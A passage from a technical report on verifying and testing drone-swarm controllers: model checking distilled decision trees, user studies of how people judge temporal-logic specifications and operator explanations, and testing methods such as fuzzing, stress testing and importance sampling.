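Two other types of network, which exchange continuous signals instead of choosing messages from a fixed list, completed the task about as often. But their trees reached a fidelity of only 84.7 and 86.3 per cent, and PRISM took three to four times as long to check them. Designers can therefore make a network easier to verify by choosing a simpler form of communication, even if the network is still unreadable.

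### Checking two drones at a time

To avoid state explosion, Farooq and Iqbal checked for collisions between two drones at a time. A team of five has 10 pairs and a team of seven has 21. The probability of at least one collision in the team cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ P(1 and 2 collide) + P(1 and 3 collide) + …

The chance that any pair of drones in a team collides is at most the sum of the chances for each pair, even if the collisions are related. This is called the union bound. If each of 10 pairs has a 0.03 per cent chance of colliding, the team's chance is at most 0.3 per cent.

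A pair's behaviour also depends on the other drones, so the researchers replaced those with statistical stand-ins, whose movements they estimated from 1,000 simulated missions. For three drones, they could also check the whole team at once, which gave a collision probability of 0.10 per cent, close to the 0.12 per cent they obtained from pairs.

The complete check, including the specifications for progress and cooperation, ran on an ordinary desktop processor:

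| Drones | Pairs | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 | 52 minutes | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 21 | 3 hours 46 minutes | 12.4 GB |

These times are short enough to repeat the check whenever engineers retrain the drones, but they depend on a small model. The positions, messages and other variables of a pair have about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, of which PRISM keeps only the roughly 160,000 it computes to be reachable. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this reduction to the limits on movement in the grid and to the deterministic environment. The number is still surprisingly low, because two drones can be placed on the grid in 160,000 ways even before counting time, messages and captured targets.

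The team of five met all the safety specifications:

| Event during a mission | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones occupy the same cell | At most 1% | 0.3% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% |
| All drones keep the minimum distance throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% |
| The team becomes deadlocked | At most 2% | 0.8% |
| All drones stay linked throughout, directly or through teammates | At least 90% | 94.3% |

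Farooq and Iqbal report that the drones met 16 of the 18 specifications. They failed two because they captured all the targets in 43.8 per cent of missions, below the required 50 per cent, and did not divide up roles often enough. Another specification requires them to capture at least three targets in 70 per cent of missions. Since there are only three targets and every mission ends by step 200, this also means capturing all the targets, so 43.8 per cent should fail that specification too. The correct total therefore appears to be 15.

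Finally, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated missions with the original networks. Collisions occurred in 0.2 per cent of them and boundary violations in 1.8 per cent. The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six specifications compared. The comparison left out the other 12, including those on deadlock and staying linked.

### What the 0.3 per cent means

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verified an approximation, and they do not claim that its errors are all on the safe side. Several details make the guarantee weaker than the 0.3 per cent figure suggests.

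The model's definition of a collision is too narrow. It counts a collision only when two drones occupy the same cell at the same time, so it misses neighbouring drones that swap cells, although real aircraft would meet halfway. The minimum-distance specification would catch this as long as the minimum is more than one cell. But it allows violations in 5 per cent of missions, and the reported result of 97.2 per cent means that they happen in 2.8 per cent. Engineers could detect swaps by also comparing each drone's new position with its teammate's previous one.

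The starting positions are also puzzling. If five drones start in independently chosen random cells, at least two will share a cell in about 2.5 per cent of missions. That is eight times the reported collision rate, so the model must either keep the drones apart at the start or ignore these cases, but the paper mentions no rule for either. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results do not cover drones that start in a cluster, so a team taking off from one small field would need a new check.

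The step from the trees back to the networks has almost no mathematical support. The researchers give a limit for it:

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε

Here p is the probability of a bad event, H is the number of steps and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree. With their figures, the limit is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203

A probability can never exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The limit would stay below 1 per cent only if the tree disagreed with the network no more than once in about 28,600 decisions, and a team of five makes five decisions at every step. The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulated missions, which the researchers could have run without building any trees. Flying the trees instead of the networks would avoid this problem, with a modest loss of performance. In the comparison,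 the networks captured all the targets in 48.2 per cent of missions, against 43.8 per cent for the trees.

Adding up the collision risks of every pair becomes less useful as the team grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at 0.03 per cent per pair the bound for the team is 1.35 per cent. The team would then fail the 1 per cent limit even if its true collision rate were below that limit. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking nearby drones in groups, but they have not tested this.

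The statistical stand-ins add another error, which the researchers put at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair of drones. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the error could reach 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the limit of 1 per cent, although the researchers write that the total stays well below it. Even for five drones, the total would be 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1 per cent. The true error is probably smaller, because 0.08 points was how much the result for the whole team, rather than for one pair, changed when the researchers used half the data. But they measured that change in one experiment, so it is not a proven maximum.

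A more careful method would give each uncertain probability a range. If a drone turned left in 3 of 100 recorded cases, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, and the model checker would assume the most dangerous value in that range. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that such ranges would raise their collision figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent and make the check two to three times slower. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to single simulated systems, including a car that judges its position from images. They also calculate how likely it is that a new environment still fits the ranges, so the guarantee weakens when conditions change instead of ceasing to apply without warning.

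The 1 per cent limit has no clear basis. Farooq and Iqbal write that US aviation guidance requires drones to have less than a 1 per cent probability of losing separation, or coming too close. They cite the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), a circular that alerts pilots to the human causes of midair collisions. The 2022 edition advises pilots on how to look out for other aircraft. It is not mandatory, its main text contains no such limit, and its only advice on drones is to stay vigilant. The simulated team would fail such a limit anyway, because its drones came too close in 2.8 per cent of missions. It is better to treat 1 per cent as the researchers' own choice, and a rather lenient one, since even at 0.3 per cent a team that flew ten missions a day would have a collision about once a month.

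### Swarms of any size

A proof that five drones are safe may not hold for six. This is a serious limitation for swarms, because operators want to add drones as a job grows and keep flying when some drop out. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs that cover every team size at once. For example, *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) checks whether two robots from a group of unknown size can ever be in a restricted area together.

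No program can determine in every case whether a swarm is safe. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) presents a method that works in some cases. It counts how many drones are in each state instead of tracking them individually. For ten identical drones with five states each, this reduces the 9.8 million combinations to 1,001. A common further step is to replace exact numbers with "none", "one" and "many", which leaves at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations however many drones the swarm has.

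The simplified model allows everything a real swarm could do, along with some things it could not. If "many" drones are searching and one leaves, either one or many may remain, so the model has to allow both. Drones in the model could therefore keep leaving forever without the searchers running out, which is impossible in a real swarm. If the model contains no violation, no swarm of any size can produce one. But if the model checker finds a violation, it may be one that no real swarm could produce, so Lomuscio and Pirovano's method can fail to give an answer.

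The method is built on PRISM and has been applied to examples such as robots searching for food. It assumes that every robot is a copy of one of a few templates, each with a finite number of states, and that the size of the swarm stays the same during a run. A proof that holds for every swarm size therefore does not cover a drone that drops out partway through, unless the template includes a state for broken drones. Robots can act alone, with their environment or all together, but the model has no separate kind of action for two neighbours. Flying drones constantly react to whichever drone is nearest, so engineers would have to find a way to represent these reactions through the environment. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) had earlier extended this kind of proof to strategic behaviour in *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*.

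*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) covers agents that use a neural network to interpret their surroundings and ordinary code to choose an action, much like a structured controller. Its example is a colony that needs at least one guard. In one version, every agent starts with 2 points of health. An agent loses 1 point by guarding and gains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 2 and dies. A check of all possible first steps shows that the colony can survive but isn't guaranteed to, because all the agents might rest.

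The proof can cover any number of agents because each agent observes which actions the others took, but not who took them or how many did. Ten guards look the same as one, so a small model can represent a colony of any size. This assumption suits the guarding game but not collision avoidance, where a drone needs the number and positions of nearby teammates. The method checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, but it can search for the smallest team size at and above which a property always holds, which would be useful for tasks that need a minimum number of drones.

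### What the tools can handle in 2026

Most tools for verifying learned robot controllers work only on fairly small networks with a simple layered structure, according to Manganaris and colleagues. Newer robots increasingly use transformers, the type of network behind language models, and researchers have only begun to verify these. Methods for verifying teams of robots are far less developed than those for single robots.

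For teams, the survey recommends splitting the proof into parts using contracts, in which each drone guarantees certain behaviour as long as its teammates meet their own guarantees. A contract might require every drone to send a warning with at least 90 per cent probability when a teammate comes within three cells. Engineers could then verify each drone against the contract without modelling the whole team. Bychkov's 22 contracts apply a similar idea to the components of a controller. But Manganaris and colleagues found that nobody had yet used contracts between agents to train or verify learned policies at the scale that real robots need.

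They expect researchers to handle larger systems by accepting weaker guarantees, such as a proof that a failure is unlikely over a short period. With a structured controller, engineers could instead verify only the safety block, using the same kind of tool that checked the StarCraft tables.

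## Do people judge readable rules correctly?

A proof can show that a swarm follows its specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification rules out every dangerous behaviour. The case for readable policies also depends on somebody reading them and reaching the right conclusion. How hard that is depends on the reader's job. An engineer usually knows that something went wrong and is looking for the cause. A certifier has to decide in advance whether the rules could ever permit an accident. An operator in flight may have only seconds to decide whether a drone is making a mistake.

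Researchers often call their methods interpretable without testing them on any of these readers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made systems easier for people to interpret. Three cited social-science research in support, but none had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret the results. User studies are expensive, so researchers tend to measure something else, such as the size of a tree or, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, computing time and memory.

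Qian and colleagues tested one of their decision trees on 50 people, who had to work out its next action in four situations from Ms. Pac-Man. They did not compare the tree with any other format, so the test cannot show that the tree helped. Following a tree to a single action is also much easier than deciding whether every action it could produce is safe.

### Sixty-two people play capture the flag

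Siu and colleagues tested the harder task. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw a small grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home. Some grids also had red opponents, which never moved but which blue had to avoid. Next to the grid was a specification in signal temporal logic that limited blue's movements. Participants chose one of three answers:

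- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can obey it and still lose.

Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag within 10 steps and return home by step 20, but does not require it to avoid a red opponent on the way. The third answer is then correct, even though it is easy to picture a winning route.

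Participants first read an introduction to the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases, with the specification shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. They got an average of 13.6 right (45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). Guessing at random among three answers would score 33 per cent. However, half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

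Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no detectable difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot explain most of the mistakes. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not detectably harder, but none had more than 49 symbols.

The most worrying result for safety is a bias towards approval. Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were wrong more than half the time when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A certifier who did the same would approve a dangerous rule because it also permits safe flights.

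Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. They were more confident in their correct answers by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity was weakly associated with higher scores.

These figures do not predict how well a professional would check a real drone. The participants had little training and lost only a 67-cent bonus for a wrong answer. A professional would know the aircraft, have more time, and may have practised looking for loopholes, but a real swarm has moving obstacles and far longer specifications. The experiment is strong evidence that a specification can be hard to judge even when each part of it has a clear meaning, but weaker evidence of what trained inspectors could achieve.

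### Does practice or training help?

The same laboratory then tried to make people better at the task. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near stationary opponents. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50 per cent.

One group only judged each specification. The other two had to support their answers by first drawing routes that obeyed it, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the specification.

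| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. The results exclude eight people who gave up.

Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to obey. Correct routes could also mislead people. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. One losing route is enough to show that a specification is invalid, so drawing three winning routes proves little if the specification allows thousands of others. One participant used a better strategy and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

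Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for borderline routes and show them to the reviewer. A model checker can already find a losing route if someone has defined losing precisely. People are most needed to spot the dangers that nobody has written down, and winning the game was only a stand-in for those.

More thorough training does not eliminate errors either. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic among 158 students from three years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used or studied the notation, most of whom worked in formal methods. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and most of them also judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. Students and researchers made similar errors, most often when translating English into formulas.

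It is easy to see how that could happen. Suppose an engineer wants a drone's warning light to come on when it detects a fault and stay on from then on. The formula

◇ fault → □ light

looks right, but it requires the light to be on from the start of any flight in which a fault ever occurs. The engineer should have written

□ (fault → □ light)

A model checker checks whatever formula it is given, even a mistaken one. Greenman and colleagues began their project after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of the subject, noticed.

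Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of these data. The trained participants were better at checking one sequence of events than Siu's participants were at the harder task of judging a whole specification. However, the 11 students in the final round did not catch violations significantly more often than they missed them. That group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the pattern resembles the bias towards approval in the capture-the-flag experiment.

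The task in the two game experiments is the closest to a certifier's work, and neither experiment showed that readable rules make approval reliable. Neither included professional certifiers or had participants judge a neural network, which would probably have been harder still. Readable rules may therefore be an improvement on neural networks, but a certifier who finds nothing wrong with them has provided only weak evidence that a swarm is safe. Certifiers may also struggle with formal proofs. In Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, a research engineer at the car-parts maker Bosch warned that presenting a safety case to outside certifiers could be difficult unless they were experts in formal verification.

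### Engineers looking for a fault

An engineer with a counterexample has an easier task than a certifier, but still has to understand the model checker's output, which lists the values of many variables at every step.

Kaleeswaran and colleagues surveyed 41 Bosch engineers. Of the 30 who gave an opinion, 24 said it was hard to check that the detailed requirements for a system's parts were consistent with the requirements for the whole. They then tested a tool that explains inconsistencies by naming the inconsistent requirements and the components they belong to, and highlighting the relevant steps and variables. Thirteen engineers who knew formal methods worked with the raw output and then with the explanations. Most found that the explanations helped them understand better and more quickly.

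This is encouraging but weak evidence. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The engineers were also rating a tool that colleagues at their own company had helped develop.

More direct evidence that readable rules can help engineers comes from real repairs, such as the one-word fix to the StarCraft controller and the improvements Jones and colleagues made to an evolved behaviour tree. In both cases, the people making the changes knew the controller thoroughly and could test the result. However, these studies did not measure whether they found faults faster or more often than engineers working with an unreadable network.

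### Explaining what a team will do

The best results for explanations come from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026). Its post-hoc method runs the team many times in simulation and records which robots complete which tasks. For each run, it draws a diagram with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones. The diagram has no arrow between two tasks that decentralised robots complete in no fixed order.

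The method also answers questions such as "why don't robots 2 and 4 do task C when only task A is complete?" It compares the situation in the question with those in which the robots did complete task C, and looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates them. It then states the missing conditions in English. If the order of the tasks is uncertain, the answer is that task B "may" be needed.

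In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and whether one task always came before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with an older method that shows a separate flowchart for each robot. In the second study, 21 people answered questions about when robots would do a task, why they had not done it, and what they would do next. With the new explanations, people gave significantly more correct answers to all three types of question and were no slower.

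Boggess and colleagues compared their method with weaker explanations rather than with no explanation. The older explanations left out conditions that might or might not apply, which put their readers at a disadvantage. Still, the studies show that a good description can help people predict how several robots will work together, which is hard to work out by reading each robot's policy separately. This would be useful to someone planning a rescue mission.

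It is less useful for finding rare dangers, because the summaries show only the three most frequent plans from 100 simulated runs. In a larger simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so any three plans would have covered only three runs. The questions also asked only what the robots would do, not whether it was safe.

### Supervising drones in flight

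An operator has to understand explanations while several drones are in flight. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied this with 90-second videos of simulated search missions. Each of 78 online workers watched one of five videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers paused each video after a drone explained its behaviour and asked viewers what was happening.

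When a single drone correctly detected mist and flew lower and slower, every viewer understood what it was doing and why. Two simultaneous events were harder to follow. With short labels next to the drones, 64 per cent of the online workers understood both events, compared with 48 per cent when the display gave detailed explanations. The 78 workers were split among five videos, so the difference may reflect only a few people's answers. Still, it suggests that an accurate explanation can contain too much for an operator to take in.

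A false explanation was a bigger problem. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Online workers answered only 23 per cent of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for the mist video. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed that a person was there. In two videos, two drones reported events at once and one of them was wrong. Only about 20 per cent of the online workers said they had looked at both drones' camera feeds in these videos.

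Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment shows that people often fail to notice when an explanation is false. They also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, meaning that people became more inclined to accept a machine's judgement and overlook evidence against it. The experiment cannot establish this, because every video included some form of explanation.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the system's verdicts, without explanations. Another could explore its reasons on a dashboard, and a third could question a chatbot that had access to the same information.

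| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The explanations improved accuracy, but people who had them did little better than the 70 per cent they would have scored by accepting all the system's verdicts. They were also more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the system was wrong, which is when a human check matters most. Asking operators how much they trust a system would not reveal this problem. Chatbot and dashboard users gave almost identical trust ratings, although the chatbot users were less likely to stand by a correct judgement.

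Nguyen and colleagues tested people reviewing alerts after an incident, not pilots making decisions in flight, and the explanations were about a classifier rather than a readable policy. Short explanations may make it easier for operators to follow what drones are doing, but neither study shows that explanations help them catch a drone's mistakes.

Both research groups recommend interfaces that encourage people to check the evidence, for example by directing them to the camera feed when a drone's detection is uncertain. Neither group tested whether this works, and checking would take operators' time. If each of 50 drones needed one 10-second check every 10 minutes, a single operator would spend 500 of every 600 seconds on them.

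## What can tests before deployment show?

People who read a swarm's rules often miss the dangerous cases, so engineers also have to watch what the drones do. Tests work the same way for a neural network as for a decision tree, because nobody has to understand the controller to see two drones collide. One failure can prove that a swarm is unsafe, but a run of successes only lets engineers estimate an upper limit on how often the swarm is likely to fail in conditions like those of the test.

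### Five stages of testing

Engineers who have trained a policy for eight search drones usually start with cheap tests that they can repeat thousands of times, then move to more expensive, more realistic ones.

1. Simple simulation. A program flies thousands of missions with simplified drones, much faster than real time. Engineers can catch bad decisions here, such as two drones dodging in the same direction, and group problems such as deadlock. They cannot catch anything that depends on details the program omits.
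2. Flight software in simulation. The software that will run on the aircraft flies in a more detailed simulation, with wind and noisy sensors. This can expose a program that sends metres where the autopilot expects centimetres, or one that treats a late message as new.
3. Hardware on the bench. Engineers connect the real computers and radios to the simulation and leave the propellers off. They can then see whether the computers keep up and whether eight radios interfere with one another.
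4. A few aircraft in a cage. Two or three drones fly behind nets, where vibration, uneven motors and the air from other propellers first affect them. Cameras on the walls often supply their positions, however, and do so far more accurately than satellites would.
5. Outdoor flights. The drones now face gusts, glare, weak radio links and satellite positions that may be metres out. Engineers add aircraft gradually, because the number of pairs that could collide grows much faster than the team.

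Bench tests matter most for very small drones, because a simulation on a desktop computer would not reveal that a drone's processor had missed a deadline. In *LEARN* (2025), Chiu, Huang and colleagues put a learned policy on 47-gram quadrotors, each with a single-core processor and 192 kilobytes of memory. The processor also had to process sensor readings, plan the route and handle the radio. Together with the policy, these tasks used about 70 per cent of its capacity, which the researchers considered the most it could take without missing deadlines.

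In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested one swarm at several of these stages. Five wheeled robots with hand-written rules had to collect items in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square without entering a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, 10 detailed ones using the same code as the real robots, and five trials with the real robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds.

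The swarm broke the rule at every stage, and for longer as the tests became more realistic. In a model built from the simple simulations, a robot was in the forbidden zone for 14 of the 200 seconds. The average was 46 seconds in the detailed simulations and 73 seconds in the real trials. The time that more than one robot spent in a surrounding buffer zone rose from 11 seconds in the detailed simulations to 44 in the real trials. Five trials are too few to measure these differences precisely. The simplest simulation was enough to show that the design needed changing, but the engineers would still have needed the later stages if it had shown no violations.

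### How many clean missions are enough?

If a swarm has a probability p of a collision in each mission, and the missions are independent, the probability of n missions without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising, with a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After ten missions without a collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate is 26 per cent. After 100, it is about 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a team needs about 3,000 missions without a collision, or about 4,700 if it decides in advance to tolerate one.

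Running 3,000 ten-minute missions is easy in simulation but rarely practical outdoors, where it would take 500 hours of flying, or 4,000 aircraft-hours for a team of eight drones.

Published tests are often much smaller. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) reports 100 simulated missions for each team size. Teams of four succeeded every time, teams of eight 99 per cent of the time and teams of two 97 per cent. Teams of four could still fail in as many as about 3 per cent of missions, and their perfect score is not evidence that they are more reliable than teams of eight.

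The bound also covers only the conditions that the simulated missions sampled. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1 per cent of real missions but never in the simulator, and the swarm has a collision in half the missions with strong gusts. Gusts then cause a collision in 0.5 per cent of real missions, five times the limit, even after 3,000 simulations without a collision. Running 3,000 simulations on one map with tiny changes has a similar weakness, because the missions are not independent samples of the places where the drones will fly.

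Team size is one of those conditions. In simulations by Chiu and colleagues, 97.5 per cent of drones in teams of eight crossed an obstacle field without a collision and reached their goals, compared with 88.2 per cent in teams of 24. The share of missions in which every drone succeeded fell much further, from 88 to 16 per cent, so the success rate per drone greatly understates the effect of team size.

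A policy needs to be tested again after any change. If engineers retrain the network after 2,000 clean missions, those successes came from a policy that will not be deployed. Records of failures also go out of date. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing learned agents, re-runs situations that caused failures during training, because the finished agent may handle them differently. If engineers used the same 3,000 missions to improve the policy, they need new missions for the final count, because the policy may now be good at the old ones in particular.

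### Searching for rare failures

Testing random missions is an inefficient way to find a failure that happens once in 100,000 flights. Engineers can search for failures deliberately instead, but they need to know what a search can show. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures occur.

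Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to control the environment instead of the aircraft. The learning program chooses disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, and earns reward for causing a failure through disturbances that are likely to occur. If the disturbances are independent, it tries to maximise

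log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + …

among the sequences x₁, x₂ and so on that end in failure. Imagine that one violent gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would push two drones together, but so would three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three gusts have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so the program should prefer them, and engineers should fix that problem first.

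Lee used adaptive stress testing to look for near misses with a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A second version of the method searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not, which is useful after a policy is changed. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies the method to controllers that work from camera images, with changes to the images as the disturbances.

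Fuzzing is a less selective search. A program repeatedly alters the test and keeps the alterations that produce new or worrying behaviour. In ordinary software, a fuzzer can look for inputs that run new lines of code. Jung, Ahad and colleagues explain in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* that this works badly for swarms, because a few missions run most of the code and later missions differ mainly in the numbers it processes. Their fuzzer instead measures how much an outside disturbance changes the drones' behaviour.

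A fuzzer tested four hand-written research programs for 24 hours each, with 4 to 15 drones. A mission counted as failed if a drone crashed or the team took about twice as long as usual. The fuzzer found 42 flaws, and the programs' developers acknowledged all of them. One program kept waiting for a crashed drone to finish its task. Another had a rule that pulled stragglers back towards the group, and the pull could grow strong enough to fly a drone into a wall.

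Jung and colleagues traced these flaws to particular rules and often fixed them in fewer than a dozen lines of code. The fixes also needed testing. Limiting the pull on stragglers prevented the crashes but often left the swarm stuck, so a second fix was needed. Two other fixes each worked alone but failed when combined, until the researchers adjusted their settings.

Later fuzzers can use a written specification as a guide. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how close a swarm is to breaking limits on speed, spacing and other quantities, then looks for tests that bring it closer. On three swarm programs, it was on average 17.75 per cent more effective and 38.4 per cent more efficient than the best earlier approach. The researchers also reproduced some of the flaws it found on small real drones.

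Its published formula for spacing, however, contains a mistake. Suppose drones must stay between 1 and 10 metres apart. The score should be the smaller of two margins, the distance above the lower limit and the distance below the upper one, but the formula takes the larger. At half a metre the margins are −0.5 and 9.5, so the formula gives 9.5. At 5 metres it gives only 5, and so rates the safe distance as less safe. The mistake may only be a misprint, since the fuzzer did find real flaws.

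Larger swarms may need more testing before deployment. The fuzzers in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) found collisions caused by false position data more often in larger swarms.

For some drone teams with learned policies, testers can use the drones' predictions to choose which missions to run. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that estimate their future reward. Because the agents share a reward, their estimates for the same starting position should roughly agree. The researchers ran only the missions in which the estimates differed widely. In one game, combining this selection with an evolutionary search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, compared with 1,250 failures in 25,000 runs of random testing.

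A "failure" here was a score among roughly the worst 5 per cent of random runs, not necessarily a collision. The method made no useful difference in one of the four games, and it made random testing less effective in a three-agent version of another. It can also miss failures when agents share a mistaken expectation, because they will agree with each other.

The failure rate in such a search is not the failure rate in service. The 1,008 failures are 23 per cent of the selected runs, but the program had selected runs that it expected to go wrong. Importance sampling corrects for this kind of selection. Engineers deliberately simulate dangerous conditions too often, then give each failure less weight:

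p ≈ (1/n) Σ P(w) / Q(w)

The sum covers the failed missions, P(w) is the real probability of the conditions w in each mission, and Q(w) is their probability in the test. Suppose strong gusts occur in 0.1 per cent of real missions, and engineers put them in half of 1,000 simulations. Fifty of the gusty missions fail and none of the calm ones do. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01 per cent. Ordinary random testing would need about 10,000 missions, on average, to produce one failure.

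Scher and colleagues warn that a badly chosen Q can make the estimate less reliable than plain random testing. Engineers also have to know P. If strong gusts actually occur in 1 per cent of missions, the estimate in this example is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not correct it.

### Using readable rules to choose tests

A tester who can read a policy knows where its decisions change. Suppose a drone flies home when its battery falls below 30 per cent and moves away from any teammate closer than 5 metres. The tester can run four missions, pairing battery levels of 29 and 31 per cent with distances of 4.9 and 5.1 metres, to check every combination of the two rules right beside their thresholds. If a program picked battery levels at random between 0 and 100 per cent and distances between 0 and 100 metres, only one mission in 25,000 on average would start between those test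 values for both battery and distance.

A neural network also has points where its decision changes, but nobody can list them by reading the weights. Testers can still start at the edges of the permitted conditions, such as the strongest wind or the smallest gap. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) presents a method that does this by default and was consistently among the fastest at finding a first failure in three test problems. But a network may switch from turning right to turning left in conditions far from those edges.

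Readable rules also let testers find what they have not tested. With a decision tree, they can list the branch endings that no test has reached, which they cannot do with a neural network. Such a list would probably have exposed the rule for blind attacks in Crespi and colleagues' tree, and a tester could then have started a simulation in exactly that situation.

A tree can also need less retesting than a network after a change. If engineers change one branch of a tree, any simulated mission in which no drone reached that branch will unfold exactly as before, provided the simulator uses the same random numbers, so they need to repeat only the other missions. Retraining a network can change its response to every observation, so they would have to repeat every mission.

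But some thresholds are properties of the whole swarm and don't appear in any rule. As radio range falls, a swarm may get slightly worse at its task and then suddenly break apart. In *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*, Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how a swarm behaves at different communication ranges, densities and noise levels. Testers could simulate radio ranges from 100 metres down to 10 and add more tests wherever the results change sharply. Both readable and unreadable policies would need these tests.

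### Crossing the sim-to-real gap

Simulated missions are useful evidence only if real aircraft behave similarly. Developers usually narrow the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulation during training. Chiu and colleagues could not model every small difference between their quadrotors, so they randomly disturbed the simulated aircraft's movements, observations and commands. A policy that works under all these variations is more likely to work on a real drone whose behavior falls within their range.

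The policy then controlled six quadrotors, without retraining, through obstacles in a warehouse and outdoors, with very few collisions. This is impressive for such small computers, but real flights provide much less statistical evidence than simulations. For example, six flights without a collision would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of up to 39 per cent.

Details of the simulator can matter a great deal. When Chiu and colleagues trained a version with more violent simulated collisions, the share of missions in which the whole team succeeded fell from 88 to 2 per cent on the simpler course. The real distance sensors could also detect other drones, but the simulated ones could not. To match the readings in training, the researchers had the software report a clear 2 metres, the longest distance the policy could receive, whenever a teammate came into view.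 Each drone therefore had to rely on radio messages to avoid its teammates, even when its sensors could detect them.

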